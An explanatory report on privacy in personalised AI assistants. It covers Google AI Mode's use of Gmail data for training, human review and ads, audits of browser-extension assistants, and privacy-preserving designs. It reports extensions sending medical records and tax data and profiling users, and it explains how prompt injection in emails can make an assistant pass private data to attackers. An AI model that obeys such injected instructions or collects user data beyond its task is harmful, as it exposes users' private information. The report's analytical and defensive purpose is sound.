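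AI graders have a similar weakness. In PDR-Bench, Liang and colleagues asked people to score pairs of reports on 15 tasks. GPT-5, the best of the three AI graders tested, agreed with these people about which report was better on a given criterion only 43% of the time. Ties counted as a possible result, so guessing would have scored below 50%. In LUNAR, agreement was 77% for personalisation and 71% for privacy, based on 40 answers.

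Other studies report higher figures. People agreed with the AI grader in over 95% of the cases they checked for *P-ContextBench*, and in 84% to 90% of those for *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. In both studies, however, people checked decisions the AI had already made, and accepting a reasonable verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently. *P-ContextBench* also has an answer key, which isn't available for advice such as where to spend a weekend.

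Even a grader that always agreed with human annotators could judge answers only against the profile. If the profile is out of date, the grader will reward the wrong suggestion. Its scores also don't show whether the user would have mentioned the important details anyway. None of these experiments let real people choose between an assistant that had read their accounts and the same assistant given a few sentences they had written themselves.

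Studies with real users are still uncommon. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found 17 studies that tailored models to simulated users and relied on AI graders, and only ten of them checked whether the graders were reliable. It found only two papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, that tested personalisation live with real users.

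## Where the data goes after the answer

LUNAR's privacy scores covered only what an assistant revealed in its answers. Once the user has an answer, the company may still hold what the assistant found, and may show some of it to reviewers, train models on it or use it to choose advertisements.

Suppose a restaurant has emailed a family: "Table for four, Saturday 6.30, two children's menus, no fish." The user has connected Gmail to Google Search and asks AI Mode where the family should eat on Sunday. AI Mode finds the email and suggests another place that opens early and serves plenty besides fish. The email is still in Gmail, but Google now has a second record of its contents.

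### Copies of a short email

To answer the question, AI Mode makes derived data: summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from personal files. A summary normally leaves out most of the original, but Google warns on its help page that if an email is brief or particularly relevant, the summary may be the email itself. The restaurant's message is ten words long, so there is little to leave out. An inference can also add information that the email doesn't state, such as that the user has two young children and eats early.

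A user who connects Gmail for AI Mode also opens it to all of Google's other Search services, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels, Translate and Discover, the feed of suggested articles in the Google app.

Google saves AI Mode's answer in the user's Search Services History, a record of past searches tied to the account, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*. This history is separate from the mailbox, so users who change their minds have to deal with both.

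| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the email from Gmail | Search loses the original | Anything from the email already in the search history |
| Disconnects Gmail from Search | Search stops reading Gmail | The existing history, and any separate connection to the Gemini app |
| Deletes the search history | Google loses that record of past answers | The email, which Search can read again if Gmail is still connected |

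Google says it can keep using the remaining history to improve its products, including by training AI models. *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads* (Shah, 2026) reports that users see a warning about leftover data when they disconnect. To withdraw completely, a user would need to disconnect Gmail first and then delete the history. Even that can't easily undo past training, because a model doesn't store each example in a separate place that Google could erase.

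### Training and human review

Google says its Search services do not train generative AI models directly on a user's Gmail inbox, or on the images and audio in their photo library. The services do train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that the models produce while answering questions. They also train on the questions, the answers and information about how the models generated the answers.

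The word "directly" makes a difference to how much data is involved. If someone with 50,000 emails asks one personal question a day and AI Mode uses ten emails each time, at most 3,650 emails a year could contribute to training, or about 7% of the mailbox. Most newsletters and delivery notices would never be used. But the 7% would not be a random sample, because the software looks for the emails that reveal most about the user's plans and tastes.

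Before training, Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material, unless it is dealing with abuse or harm. Fast Company Middle East describes the information as removed, but Google only promises to take steps to reduce it. Doing so may also make the example less useful. If Google takes out mentions of the children, the early dinner and the fish, a model can learn little about choosing a restaurant for this family.

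Some of the data also goes to human reviewers, including trained staff at outside companies. They judge whether AI Mode's answers were inaccurate, harmful or poor, and suggest better ones. They may see data derived from emails and files, which can again include the full text of a short email. With Google Photos, they see summaries, inferences and any images the AI has generated from the library. They see the user's own pictures only in cases of abuse or harm, or when the user sends feedback.

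Google disconnects these interactions from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, again with an exception for abuse or harm. That protects most people reasonably well from a reviewer who has no reason to look for them, but less well when the text itself identifies someone, as a booking that lists a hotel, a date and an unusual surname might. Google does not say what share of interactions reviewers read, so it is hard to estimate anyone's chance of having an email reviewed.

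Google advises users not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information that they wouldn't want seen by a reviewer or used to train a model. Users can refuse the whole connection, but few could follow Google's advice and still connect their main email account, because a mailbox that is useful for finding bookings usually also contains medical appointments and family arguments.

A user's choice not to connect Gmail doesn't apply to files they upload to AI Mode. Depending on their settings, Google may also use those files to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers.

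### The October 2026 advertising change

In 2017 Google promised not to show ads based on people's Gmail messages. Until October 2026, its privacy policy said "We don't show you personalized ads" based on content in Gmail, Drive and Photos. The version that took effect on 16 October keeps that sentence but adds an exception, "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to Google services with personalised advertising. Ghedin (2026) compares the two versions in *Blink and you missed it*.

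*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community in Taiwan, describes two further changes Google made. Under the first, Search may process some of the data from connected apps to personalise content, including ads. The second adds personalised content from Google services to a user's "interests and activity" as a basis for ads. In the policy's example of that content, which is much like the family's trip, Search reads a hotel booking in an email and suggests things to do nearby.

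The change followed months of uncertainty. Earlier in 2026, Fast Company Middle East asked Google whether it was using Personal Intelligence to target ads outside AI Mode. Allie Bodack, a spokesperson, replied, "that's not the case today". But Google already used people's search history for advertising, and answers based on Gmail were going into that history. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was unacceptable that users had to rely on a journalist's questions to learn how their emails might affect advertising.

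Google responded to reports of the new policy by saying that connecting apps is opt-in. It said ads would continue to be relevant to the query, the context of the response and the user's interests, and would not be based directly on the user's inbox or photo library. Google also says that advertisers can't see either, and that it doesn't personalise ads using sensitive categories such as health, race, religion or sexual orientation. *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) also reports that Google doesn't give advertisers a user's name or email address without permission.

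Under these limits, a restaurant can't buy a list of families who dislike fish, and the policy change does not affect anyone who keeps Gmail and Photos disconnected from Google's other services. But Google's promise about the inbox does not cover data derived from it. Google says on its help page that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences to personalise the user's experience, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads".

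Suppose a user who will be in Lisbon asks only "Where should we eat on Sunday?" AI Mode finds the city in an email and recommends restaurants there. An advertising system that matches ads to the response can then show one for a Lisbon restaurant. For the user, the result may be much the same as if the advertising system had read the email itself.

The limit on sensitive categories is also hard to apply in some cases. If AI Mode recommends gluten-free restaurants because a friend has coeliac disease, it is unclear from Google's general statement whether an ad for a gluten-free bakery would count as food advertising or as advertising based on health.

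Google's point about opting in is weaker for people who connected their accounts before 16 October. The policy then still ruled out ads based on Gmail, but anoni.net cites a report in The Verge that these people may now see such ads. Shah thinks most people would not have agreed to the advertising clause if Google had asked them. Google could test that guess by asking separately for permission to personalise answers and to personalise ads.

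Whether Google uses Gmail and Photos data for ads depends on the product. Shah reports that data the Gemini app takes from these services isn't used for ads, and that people who disconnect them from Search can still use them in Gemini. Ghedin read the policy more broadly and thought content shared with Gemini would also be available for ads. Shah's account fits the policy's wording better. *Google 隱私權政策裡 Gmail 與相簿資料的廣告例外* (2026), the Chinese version of anoni.net's article, notes that the policy names Search, not Gemini, as the service that processes this data for ads. It adds that My Ad Center, where users manage Google's ads, is separate from the setting that connects Gmail.

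Google has a strong incentive to use this data. Its parent company earned 73% of its revenue from advertising in 2025, according to Fast Company Middle East. Information that helps an assistant recommend a restaurant is also valuable to competing restaurants. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the magazine that email reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, and often predicts what people will buy better than their browsing does.

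### How other companies' terms compare

OpenAI separates training from personalisation more clearly than Google does. It uses people's conversations to further train and improve ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). People who opt out can still use the assistant. OpenAI also says it does not train its general models on data from connected Google apps, with some exceptions.

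| | Google AI Mode with Gmail | ChatGPT, personal plans | ChatGPT, business plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Yes | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not by default |
| Training on connected email | On summaries, excerpts and inferences | Not for Google apps, with some exceptions | Not by default |
| How to avoid training on email | Keep Gmail disconnected and delete any existing history | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Keep the default |

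An answer can copy connected data into the conversation. If ChatGPT reads an email and replies "You have a table for four on Saturday at 6.30", those details are now in the chat. OpenAI says that the training setting on personal plans applies to "eligible" conversation content, and that further restrictions on some sources can exclude connected information or particular tool responses. Users who want to be sure that such a reply won't train a model can turn the setting off.

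A company may also keep information from an email without training on it. In its *Google App for ChatGPT Data Controls FAQ*, OpenAI says that if memory is on, eligible information from connected Google apps may help personalise ChatGPT, although ChatGPT can't save new memories when it uses some sources or does some kinds of task. In June, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, quoted an OpenAI help page as saying that ChatGPT may also create an indexed copy of the connected content and keep it in sync. This makes searching faster, but it means OpenAI may hold a copy of a mailbox that Google already stores.

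OpenAI's *App security whitepaper* describes two designs that business customers can choose between. The first fetches relevant excerpts when an employee asks a question and adds only those, not the full file, to the chat, where they are treated like any other text. The second indexes approved material in advance, which improves search but requires OpenAI to store more data. In both designs, the customer's settings control how long OpenAI keeps the data.

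Google's Search services seem to have more freedom with Gmail data than outside companies do. OpenAI refers to data-use limits specific to Google apps. In October 2026 LlamaIndex, which makes software for connecting AI models to documents, added restrictions on AI training to its terms for Google Workspace data, according to ConductAtlas' *Recent policy changes* (2026). Both sets of limits probably reflect Google's rules for developers who want access to its users' accounts. If so, a user who connects Gmail to a competitor may get stronger limits on training than one who connects it to Google Search, but another company then has access to the data.

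Meta is moving in the same direction as Google on training. On 19 October, ConductAtlas, which automatically detects changes to companies' terms, recorded a new clause in the Threads privacy policy under which Meta uses people's interactions with AI to improve its own AI. The clause is about Threads, so it doesn't establish what happens to the emails or payment records that Muse can read.

On Apple devices, the terms depend partly on which company's model handles the request. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* describes the same control over whether conversations are used for training as in ChatGPT. It also describes a Temporary Chat mode in the ChatGPT apps and website, which doesn't save conversations to the account or use them to improve models. These terms don't cover what Siri does with messages and photos. Microsoft's workplace connectors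 follow each employee's existing permissions, which control who can open a document but not how long a copy is kept.

### The 2025 audit of browser assistants

Company terms describe what a company intends or reserves the right to do, but researchers can sometimes check what its software sends. In *Big Help or Big Brother* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues examined the ten most popular AI assistants available as browser extensions. An extension can read what appears in the browser, so it may see a medical record or a tax form even if the user never connects an account.

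The researchers recorded the network traffic while using each assistant on public and private pages. Nine of the ten assistants generated their answers on remote servers, and some started doing so automatically when the user ran a search. The assistants sent anything from part of a page to its entire underlying code. An assistant has to send some text if its model runs on a remote server, but a question about one paragraph rarely requires the whole page.

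One extension, Merlin, also collected what people typed into forms. During the tests it sent medical records from a university health portal, student records and a social security number entered on a US tax website. Merlin and two other extensions, Sider and TinaMind, sent data to Google Analytics, a service that websites use to measure their visitors, although this was not necessary to answer a question. Merlin and Sider shared identifiers for the user and the chat. Merlin also shared the user's questions, which the researchers thought could allow tracking and advertising across Google's platforms.

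Vekaria and colleagues then tested whether the assistants built profiles. They revealed clues about a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then asked questions to see whether the assistant had inferred these traits and was using them. In the search tests, four assistants showed signs of profiling on all five traits and carried the information over to later, unrelated questions. Harpa personalised its answers only within the same context, and Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling.

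Profiling tests of this kind can't show what happens on a company's servers. An assistant that gives no sign of a profile may still have stored the data, and one whose answers seem to reflect a user's age may have found it in text it had just received. The traffic recordings are much stronger evidence because they show what left the browser.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. The extensions were separate products, several built on other companies' models, and may have changed since 2025. They also worked differently from connected apps, where the user chooses a particular service. The audit still shows that users can tell almost nothing from a helpful answer about how much data the assistant collected to produce it.

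The frequency of such leaks is also hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as a leak. Vekaria and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding that 2.13% of Chrome extensions, with over 60 million users in total, could leak sensitive information such as passwords and browsing history. They also cite Ling and colleagues' finding that 92% of extensions collected data in ways that contradicted their stated practices. An extension can contradict its stated practices by collecting fairly trivial data, so the second figure doesn't mean that 92% exposed sensitive information.

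### What harmless records can reveal

An assistant can work out that somebody is ill without seeing a medical record. Vekaria and colleagues cite a study in which Staab and colleagues gave language models limited samples of people's online activity, such as Reddit posts. The models' first guess about a private trait was right 85% of the time on average, though some traits are easier to guess than others. An inbox usually contains much more about a person than a few public posts do.

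Journalist David Pierce tried Spark, a Google agent, for The Verge. With access to Pierce's Gmail, Spark worked out the exact ages of both children, a spouse's dietary preferences and the names of the whole family, according to Fast Company Middle East. Each fact would help with a restaurant booking, but Pierce disliked seeing an agent treat the information as something to mine instead of protect.

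Weak clues become much stronger evidence when a system combines them. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a particular illness, and a certain kind of purchase is five times as common among people with the illness as among everyone else. Seeing that purchase multiplies the odds that a person has the illness by five, from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. Two more independent clues of the same strength, such as a repeated calendar entry and a question in an old chat, would raise the odds to 125:99, or about 56%.

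A friend would learn little from any one of the three records, but together they make the illness more likely than not. Real clues often overlap, which makes the true probability lower than this calculation suggests. Even by this calculation, the guess would be wrong for 44% of the people it was applied to, and an answer or ad based on it could embarrass someone who isn't ill.

Google acknowledges that the data Gemini shares with connected apps, and the insights it draws from that data, may relate to race, religion, health and other sensitive topics. Users sometimes want these inferences, because an assistant that can infer an allergy from past orders will be better at choosing restaurants. They become a problem when a company keeps them or uses them for something unrelated, such as advertising.

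### The wrong recipient, theft and hostile emails

A correct answer can still expose someone if another person sees or hears it. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026), Salha-Galvan and Xu give the example of a user who asks an assistant "What should I do this morning?" and gets a reminder about a sensitive medical appointment. The reminder is fine on a private phone, but not through a speaker in a shared office. Recommendations and ads can also reveal things about the user to someone else looking at the screen, even if they don't state any fact about the user.

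The recipient may also be another program. A shopping agent could send the user's home address to an outside tool that doesn't need it, and the answer wouldn't show that it had. A web search can also pass on personal details. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use information from a conversation to write its search queries, so a search for restaurants near a hotel may reveal where the user is staying. OpenAI restricts web access for some connected sources.

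Even a small risk builds up with regular use. If an assistant had a hypothetical 1% chance of inappropriately exposing information in each task, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one exposure in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Account theft becomes more damaging when an assistant can search everything. A thief who gets into an email account can already read the messages, but has to know what to look for. An assistant can find the passport scan and summarise the bank letters in a minute. If the user has connected accounts from different companies, someone who steals the assistant account may also be able to read email without breaking into the email account. Saved memories and old answers hold more information, possibly including details from emails the user has since deleted.

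Attackers don't always need the password either. In a prompt injection, they put instructions in text that an assistant will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and may mistake the attacker's instructions for the user's. Almost anyone can send an email to a connected account, so the owner can't keep hostile text away from the assistant just by being careful about what they click.

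The damage from an attack depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only read email and answer its owner might give misleading advice, while one that can also send messages, open web pages or use other tools might pass private information to the attacker. Google lets AI Mode read Wallet data but not move money, which limits the harm if an attack succeeds. OpenAI restricts web access and the saving of memories, which could also help by leaving attackers fewer ways to extract information and making it harder for a hostile instruction to affect later conversations.

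### Auditing the whole system

Salha-Galvan and Xu argue that testing the model alone would miss many of these problems. A company might prove that its model has not memorised anyone's emails, yet the assistant could still retrieve the wrong email, send it to an outside tool and save a sensitive inference. Privacy therefore depends on the whole system, including its memory, searches, connected apps and behaviour over time, and that system could fail even if each component passed its own test.

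Salha-Galvan and Xu want auditors to follow users through many interactions instead of grading single answers, and to check what the system retrieves, sends and keeps as well as what it says. They also want audits to cover what the system can infer about a user and what an observer could learn from its recommendations. Recent tests they cite support the concern, with assistants retrieving sensitive information indiscriminately and agents collecting data they didn't need.

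The paper makes its case by argument, without an experiment or leak rates for current products. Its standard also depends on judgement. Salha-Galvan and Xu accept that assistants have to make inferences, but object to sensitive ones that go beyond what is necessary or reasonably expected. People's expectations may change as they get used to assistants, so an auditor would have to specify in advance what a system may read or infer, for what purpose, and who may receive the result.

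Getting access to the data is a bigger practical obstacle. Vekaria and colleagues could audit browser extensions from outside because the data had to leave the user's computer. When Google Search reads Gmail, the data moves between Google's own services, where outside researchers can't record it. Independent auditors would need Google's cooperation, or a legal right to inspect its systems, to learn which emails AI Mode read for the Sunday dinner and what it kept afterwards.

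With that access, auditors could also test whether reading the data improved the answer. Salha-Galvan and Xu propose measuring privacy and usefulness together, because an assistant with no data would be private but couldn't personalise anything. An auditor could repeat the restaurant request with access to the whole mailbox, then with only the hotel booking and the ten-word email. If the suggestions were equally good, the assistant didn't need to read the rest of the mailbox.

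## Ways to personalise without handing the data over

If one hotel booking and one ten-word email are enough to plan Sunday's dinner, the assistant doesn't need the rest of the mailbox. A system can expose less personal data by sending fewer records to the model, splitting the work between a server and the user's device, keeping everything on the device, or using servers whose operators can't see the data. These methods differ in whom they keep the data from and how much of the benefit of personalisation they preserve.

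### Sending fewer records

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than a purpose requires. Systems that search a user's history often don't do this, because they fetch a fixed number of records for every question. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ENOUGH, which adds records one at a time and stops when the next one isn't worth adding, even if that means using none.

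A dense retriever first finds up to 20 candidate records. A small model, the controller, then compares the value of adding each one with the value of stopping, and can choose at most ten. To train the controller, the researchers used past cases in which they knew what the user had written or chosen, and scored possible sets of records S:

J(S) = g(S) + β·p(S) − λ·c(S)

Here g is how much more likely the language model is to produce the user's real response with the records than without them. The penalty, c, is the length of the records in tokens, and β and λ are the weights on the terms other than g. The term p measures whether the records help because they are this user's. To calculate it, the researchers replaced a record with similar ones from three other people and subtracted the average benefit of the replacements from the benefit of the original. If a stranger's review of some headphones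 predicts the user's next rating as well as the user's own review does, the user's review has revealed nothing personal.

The tests covered six tasks, including tagging films, predicting star ratings and writing headlines in a user's style. Liu and colleagues first tested a system that always supplies the same number of records.

| Records supplied | Quality index | Tokens added | Answers worse than with no records |
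|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

One record about the user provided 55% of the largest gain, and three provided 90%. Ten records did worse than three, and made nearly a third of the answers worse than they were with no user data.

ENOUGH beat eight other methods on all six tasks, but by small margins. It tagged 53.9% of films correctly, for example, compared with 52.1% for the next best method. It used an average of 510 tokens of records, compared with 905 for its strongest competitor overall, and was slightly faster. Adding three more records after its stopping point made the results worse in 35.9% of cases and improved the overall score J in only 9.9%.

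A user's own records raised the model's score for predicting the real response by 0.041 per token, while closely matched records from other people raised it by 0.024. More than half of the apparent benefit of personal data therefore came from having a relevant example, whoever had written it, and an assistant could get that part from public examples.

The privacy this provides depends on where the selection happens. The retriever still searches the user's whole history, even when the controller adds nothing. If both run on the user's device, the assistant's provider sees only the chosen records. If they run at a company that already stores the mailbox, the company holds as much data as before, although fewer emails appear in its summaries and excerpts.

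ENOUGH also minimises length rather than sensitivity, so it penalises a one-line message about a diagnosis less than a long film review. A version built for privacy would need a higher penalty for the diagnosis, and somebody would have to decide how much higher. The tests also didn't include email, because the public files for the benchmark's email task don't contain the messages.

### Drafting on a server, revising on the device

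Salemi (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, presents a method called P3 that sends the server no records at all. A large model on the server drafts the answer from the question alone. A small model on the user's device, which can read the private records, corrects the draft as it goes:

1. The device finds ten relevant records and lists any identifiers in them, such as phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth.
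2. The server, which has only the question, proposes the next ten tokens of the answer.
3. For each token T, the small model compares the probability it gives that token with the probability of its own most likely token, T*. It accepts the draft token if P(T)/P(T*) is at least 0.05.
4. At the first token that fails, the device substitutes T* and discards the rest of the draft.
5. The device sends the accepted text back with a placeholder in place of any listed identifier. The server continues from there, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

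Suppose the server drafts "try the seafood" for the family whose child won't eat fish. The small model has read the restaurant's email, and gives "seafood" a probability of 0.01 and "pizza" 0.40. The ratio is 0.025, so the device changes the word to "pizza". If the draft had said "grill", with a probability of 0.10, the ratio would have been 0.25 and the word would have stayed. The large model therefore writes most of the answer, and the small one changes a word only when it clearly conflicts with the records.

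Under the paper's stated rule, a lower threshold accepts more of the server's draft, but its discussion of the results describes a lower threshold as stricter.

Salemi tested P3 on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, using each person's earlier questions as the private records. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the points that mattered to that person.

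| System | Qwen 2.5 models | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with records | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Large model on the server, no records | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P3 | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model on the server, with records | 0.492 | 0.640 |

According to the paper, P3 reaches 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality of full access, depending on the models and subject. Those figures overstate the method's benefit, because the large model reached about 85% without any records. P3 kept about half of the improvement that came from personal data. The records raised the Qwen server's score by 0.068, and P3 kept 0.038 of that, or 56%. For Gemma, it kept 43%.

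To measure leakage, Salemi gave another AI model the question and the finished answer, and asked it to pick the right user from five similar profiles. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 22.5% of the time when the server had answered from the question alone and 24% with P3. In a second test, the model had to choose the user's occupation, religion, location or another trait from five options. It was right 55% of the time without P3, 58.5% with it, and always right when the server had the full records.

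Each test had only 200 examples, too few to rule out a somewhat larger leak. The differences were three extra successes in the first test and seven in the second. The operator of a real server would also know which of the server's words the device had replaced, which the attacker in these tests did not. The identifier filter looks for patterns such as card numbers, so it would not catch the word "gluten-free". But most of the leakage came from the question, which P3 does not hide.

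P3 is also slow. An average answer took 23.6 seconds, including 4.9 for the small model. The experiments ran on data-centre chips, which phones don't have. The small model wrote only 9.2% of the tokens, so most of the computing stayed with the provider. Salemi couldn't use GPT or Gemini as the large model because their interfaces don't let another program edit an answer midway and then have the model continue. Providers would have to add that option before anyone could use P3 with a leading assistant.

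The experiment did not include web search, where some disclosure is hard to avoid. To find restaurants near the user's hotel, for example, the device can withhold the booking, the surname and the children's ages, but it must share the neighbourhood.

### Keeping everything on the device

A device can avoid sending anything to an AI provider if it also writes the answer, but it then has to use a smaller model. In Salemi's experiment, small models with personal records scored slightly lower on average than large models without them, so the records didn't fully make up for the smaller model.

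A small model may be good enough for a narrower job. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes a Firefox extension that suggests what to do next during a web search. The extension records queries, clicks and the time spent on each page, and stores them in the browser. A simple model predicts the user's next step, such as opening the third result or making the query more specific. A language model with about 2.7 billion parameters, also running in the browser, turns the prediction into a suggestion. Accepting a suggestion makes the same prediction more likely in similar situations, and dismissing it makes that prediction less likely.

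Eighteen people aged 21 to 32, recruited at a university, used the extension on their own laptops for three weeks. The first week, when the extension showed no suggestions, was the baseline.

| Measure | Week 1, no suggestions | Weeks 2–3, with suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per session | 6.8 | 5.2 | −24% |
| Words per query | 3.5 | 4.1 | +17% |

Both changes were statistically significant. Participants accepted 36.4% of the suggestions and rated their usefulness 6.1 out of 7. After learning from each person, the extension predicted the next step correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the better of two generic versions.

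The study had no separate control group, so people may have searched differently in the later weeks for other reasons, such as having different things to look up. No one received unpersonalised suggestions, which might have shortened sessions just as much. The researchers did not check whether people found what they wanted, and a session can also be shorter because someone gave up.

The browsing record stayed on the laptop, but the search engine still received every query. It may have learned more from each one than before, because queries became longer. The extension also needs a powerful computer. On a MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, the model wrote about nine tokens a second, so a 40-token suggestion would take more than four seconds.

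Phone makers are trying to make on-device models faster. In July 2026 Google released a version of its small Gemma 4 model for the chip in its Pixel phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the Pixel 10 can use it to plan trips and suggest recipes offline. An offline model can find the hotel's name in a stored booking, but it can't check whether a restaurant is open this Sunday.

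Malicious software can read any data on a phone that the owner can read. In October, Google announced AISeal, which protects the data that on-device AI uses even if an attacker takes over Android, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護* (2026).

### Sealed cloud processing

A large model in a data centre could use personal records privately, with no loss of answer quality, if nobody there could read them. End-to-end encryption, which hides a message from the company that carries it, won't work here because the model needs readable text. Programs can compute on encrypted data, but Salemi notes that this often slows them down more than a thousandfold. Apple and Google instead decrypt the data only inside a sealed part of the server.

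Protecting data on a provider's servers starts with hardware isolation. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses and separates it from the rest of the machine, so an administrator who controls the machine can't read it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system for its Gemini models that uses this kind of isolation and gives staff no way to log in and run commands, even in an emergency. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and discard their storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

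The user's device also needs proof that it is talking to such a server and not to an ordinary one. Remote attestation provides it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the company's system, describes roughly this sequence:

1. When the server starts, a security chip lets only approved software run and takes a measurement of it. The measurement is a number calculated from the code, and changes if anyone alters the code.
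2. The server signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract from the chip.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove one without outsiders noticing.
4. If the measurement is there, the device encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can open it.
5. The server answers and deletes the request.

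Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address. An attacker who broke into one server would then get a small, arbitrary share of requests and couldn't pick out a particular person's.

Attestation shows which software is running, but researchers need to examine that software to judge whether it is safe. Apple promised to publish every production version within 90 days of logging it, along with some of the source code. A flaw could therefore be in use for up to three months before outsiders had the code to find it.

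Google publishes digests, or fingerprints, of its server programs. An auditor can use a digest to confirm that the program in use is the one they reviewed, but not to learn what the program does. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. People outside the company therefore had to rely largely on an audit that Google had commissioned, which NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) summarises. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the auditors found three problems with attestation, as well as a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the leak low risk because traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person. The full report by NCC Group (2025) also notes that the audit did not cover parts of the relay and of attestation,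 among other gaps.

Users also have to trust whoever controls the keys. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits praised much of Apple's design for Private Cloud Compute, but warned that attestation gives users limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Apple has since reduced this dependence in part of the system. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two independent manufacturers for the components most able to leak data. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

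Apple and Google already use these systems in their products. Apple uses Google's data centres for its most demanding AI tasks, such as those that need complex reasoning or several tools. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rebuilt Siri runs on a custom Gemini model, and Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the company never stores the data. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy* reports that Google first used its system for Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions on the Pixel 10, and for summaries in its Recorder app.

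AI Mode's handling of Gmail doesn't meet the same standard, because Google keeps the answers and reviewers may see data derived from emails.

Google's original design for sealed processing discards a user's data at the end of each session. In September 2026 the company announced a memory that lasts between sessions and works across devices (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). An assistant that remembers the family's tastes is more useful, but the stored data remains a target for attackers long after the user has had an answer.

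### Bad answers and new terms

A sealed server can misread an email or rely on an outdated one as easily as an ordinary server can. Attestation doesn't stop prompt injection either, because a server can run exactly the published software and still follow a hostile instruction in an email. Sealing may make some errors harder to fix, since the company's reviewers can't see a bad answer unless the user sends it to them.

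These methods also do not prevent intrusive answers. An on-device or sealed system would hide the friend's coeliac disease from the company but could still reveal it to everyone on the trip.

The provider can also change its terms. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reported Google's new advertising policy nine months after the first users had connected their accounts. Terms can also improve, as they did in November, when Google began letting people save their Gemini chats without allowing it to train on them (Bonggolto, 2026, *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline*).

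Technical designs change too. Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own servers, which was part of its appeal. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) describes the pop-up Apple added to ask for permission first when it began using Google's servers. The public log lets researchers see that Apple has changed the software, but it doesn't stop Apple from approving a version that keeps more data. A company can't apply new terms to data it doesn't have, so records that never left the user's device are better protected against such changes.

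## Consent and the law

When a company holds a user's email, the user's main protection is the right to refuse permission to use it. Google asks for permission on a settings page, where the user presses "Connect" beside Google Workspace or Google Photos. That click shows that the user agreed, but not that they understood what they were agreeing to, wanted all of it or could easily have refused.

### Four conditions for consent

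The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. People must also be able to withdraw their consent. Connecting an inbox to an AI assistant meets some of these conditions better than others.

Consent is informed if people know who will use their data and what for. A careful reader can learn about training and human review from Google's help page. But even someone who fully understands the terms may not know what they are disclosing, because nobody remembers what is in 50,000 emails and the software draws its inferences only after the user consents.

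Consent is specific if it covers a particular purpose, not a bundle of them. The Gmail connection does poorly by this standard. In April, Google's help page offered one button for all of Workspace, which then meant Gmail but would later include Calendar and Drive. Someone who pressed it to find hotel bookings also agreed to share documents that Search couldn't yet read, including with Maps, Shopping and the other Search services. Users also had to let Google save their search activity and personalise their results. In the Gemini app, people can choose which apps to link, but Google vice-president Josh Woodward also promoted a setup that connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search "in a single tap", as Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* reports.

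An assistant could instead ask for access each time it needs personal data. If a user asks about restaurants near "my hotel", it would request permission to find the booking and nothing else. Each request takes an extra click, and people who see many of them may start approving them without reading, which would make their consent less informed even though it is more specific.

A company can also change what it uses personal data for after a user consents, as Google did when it added advertising in October. A user who agreed in January to better restaurant suggestions had not agreed to that. The company can announce the change and treat continued use as acceptance, but continued use is poor evidence that users noticed the change.

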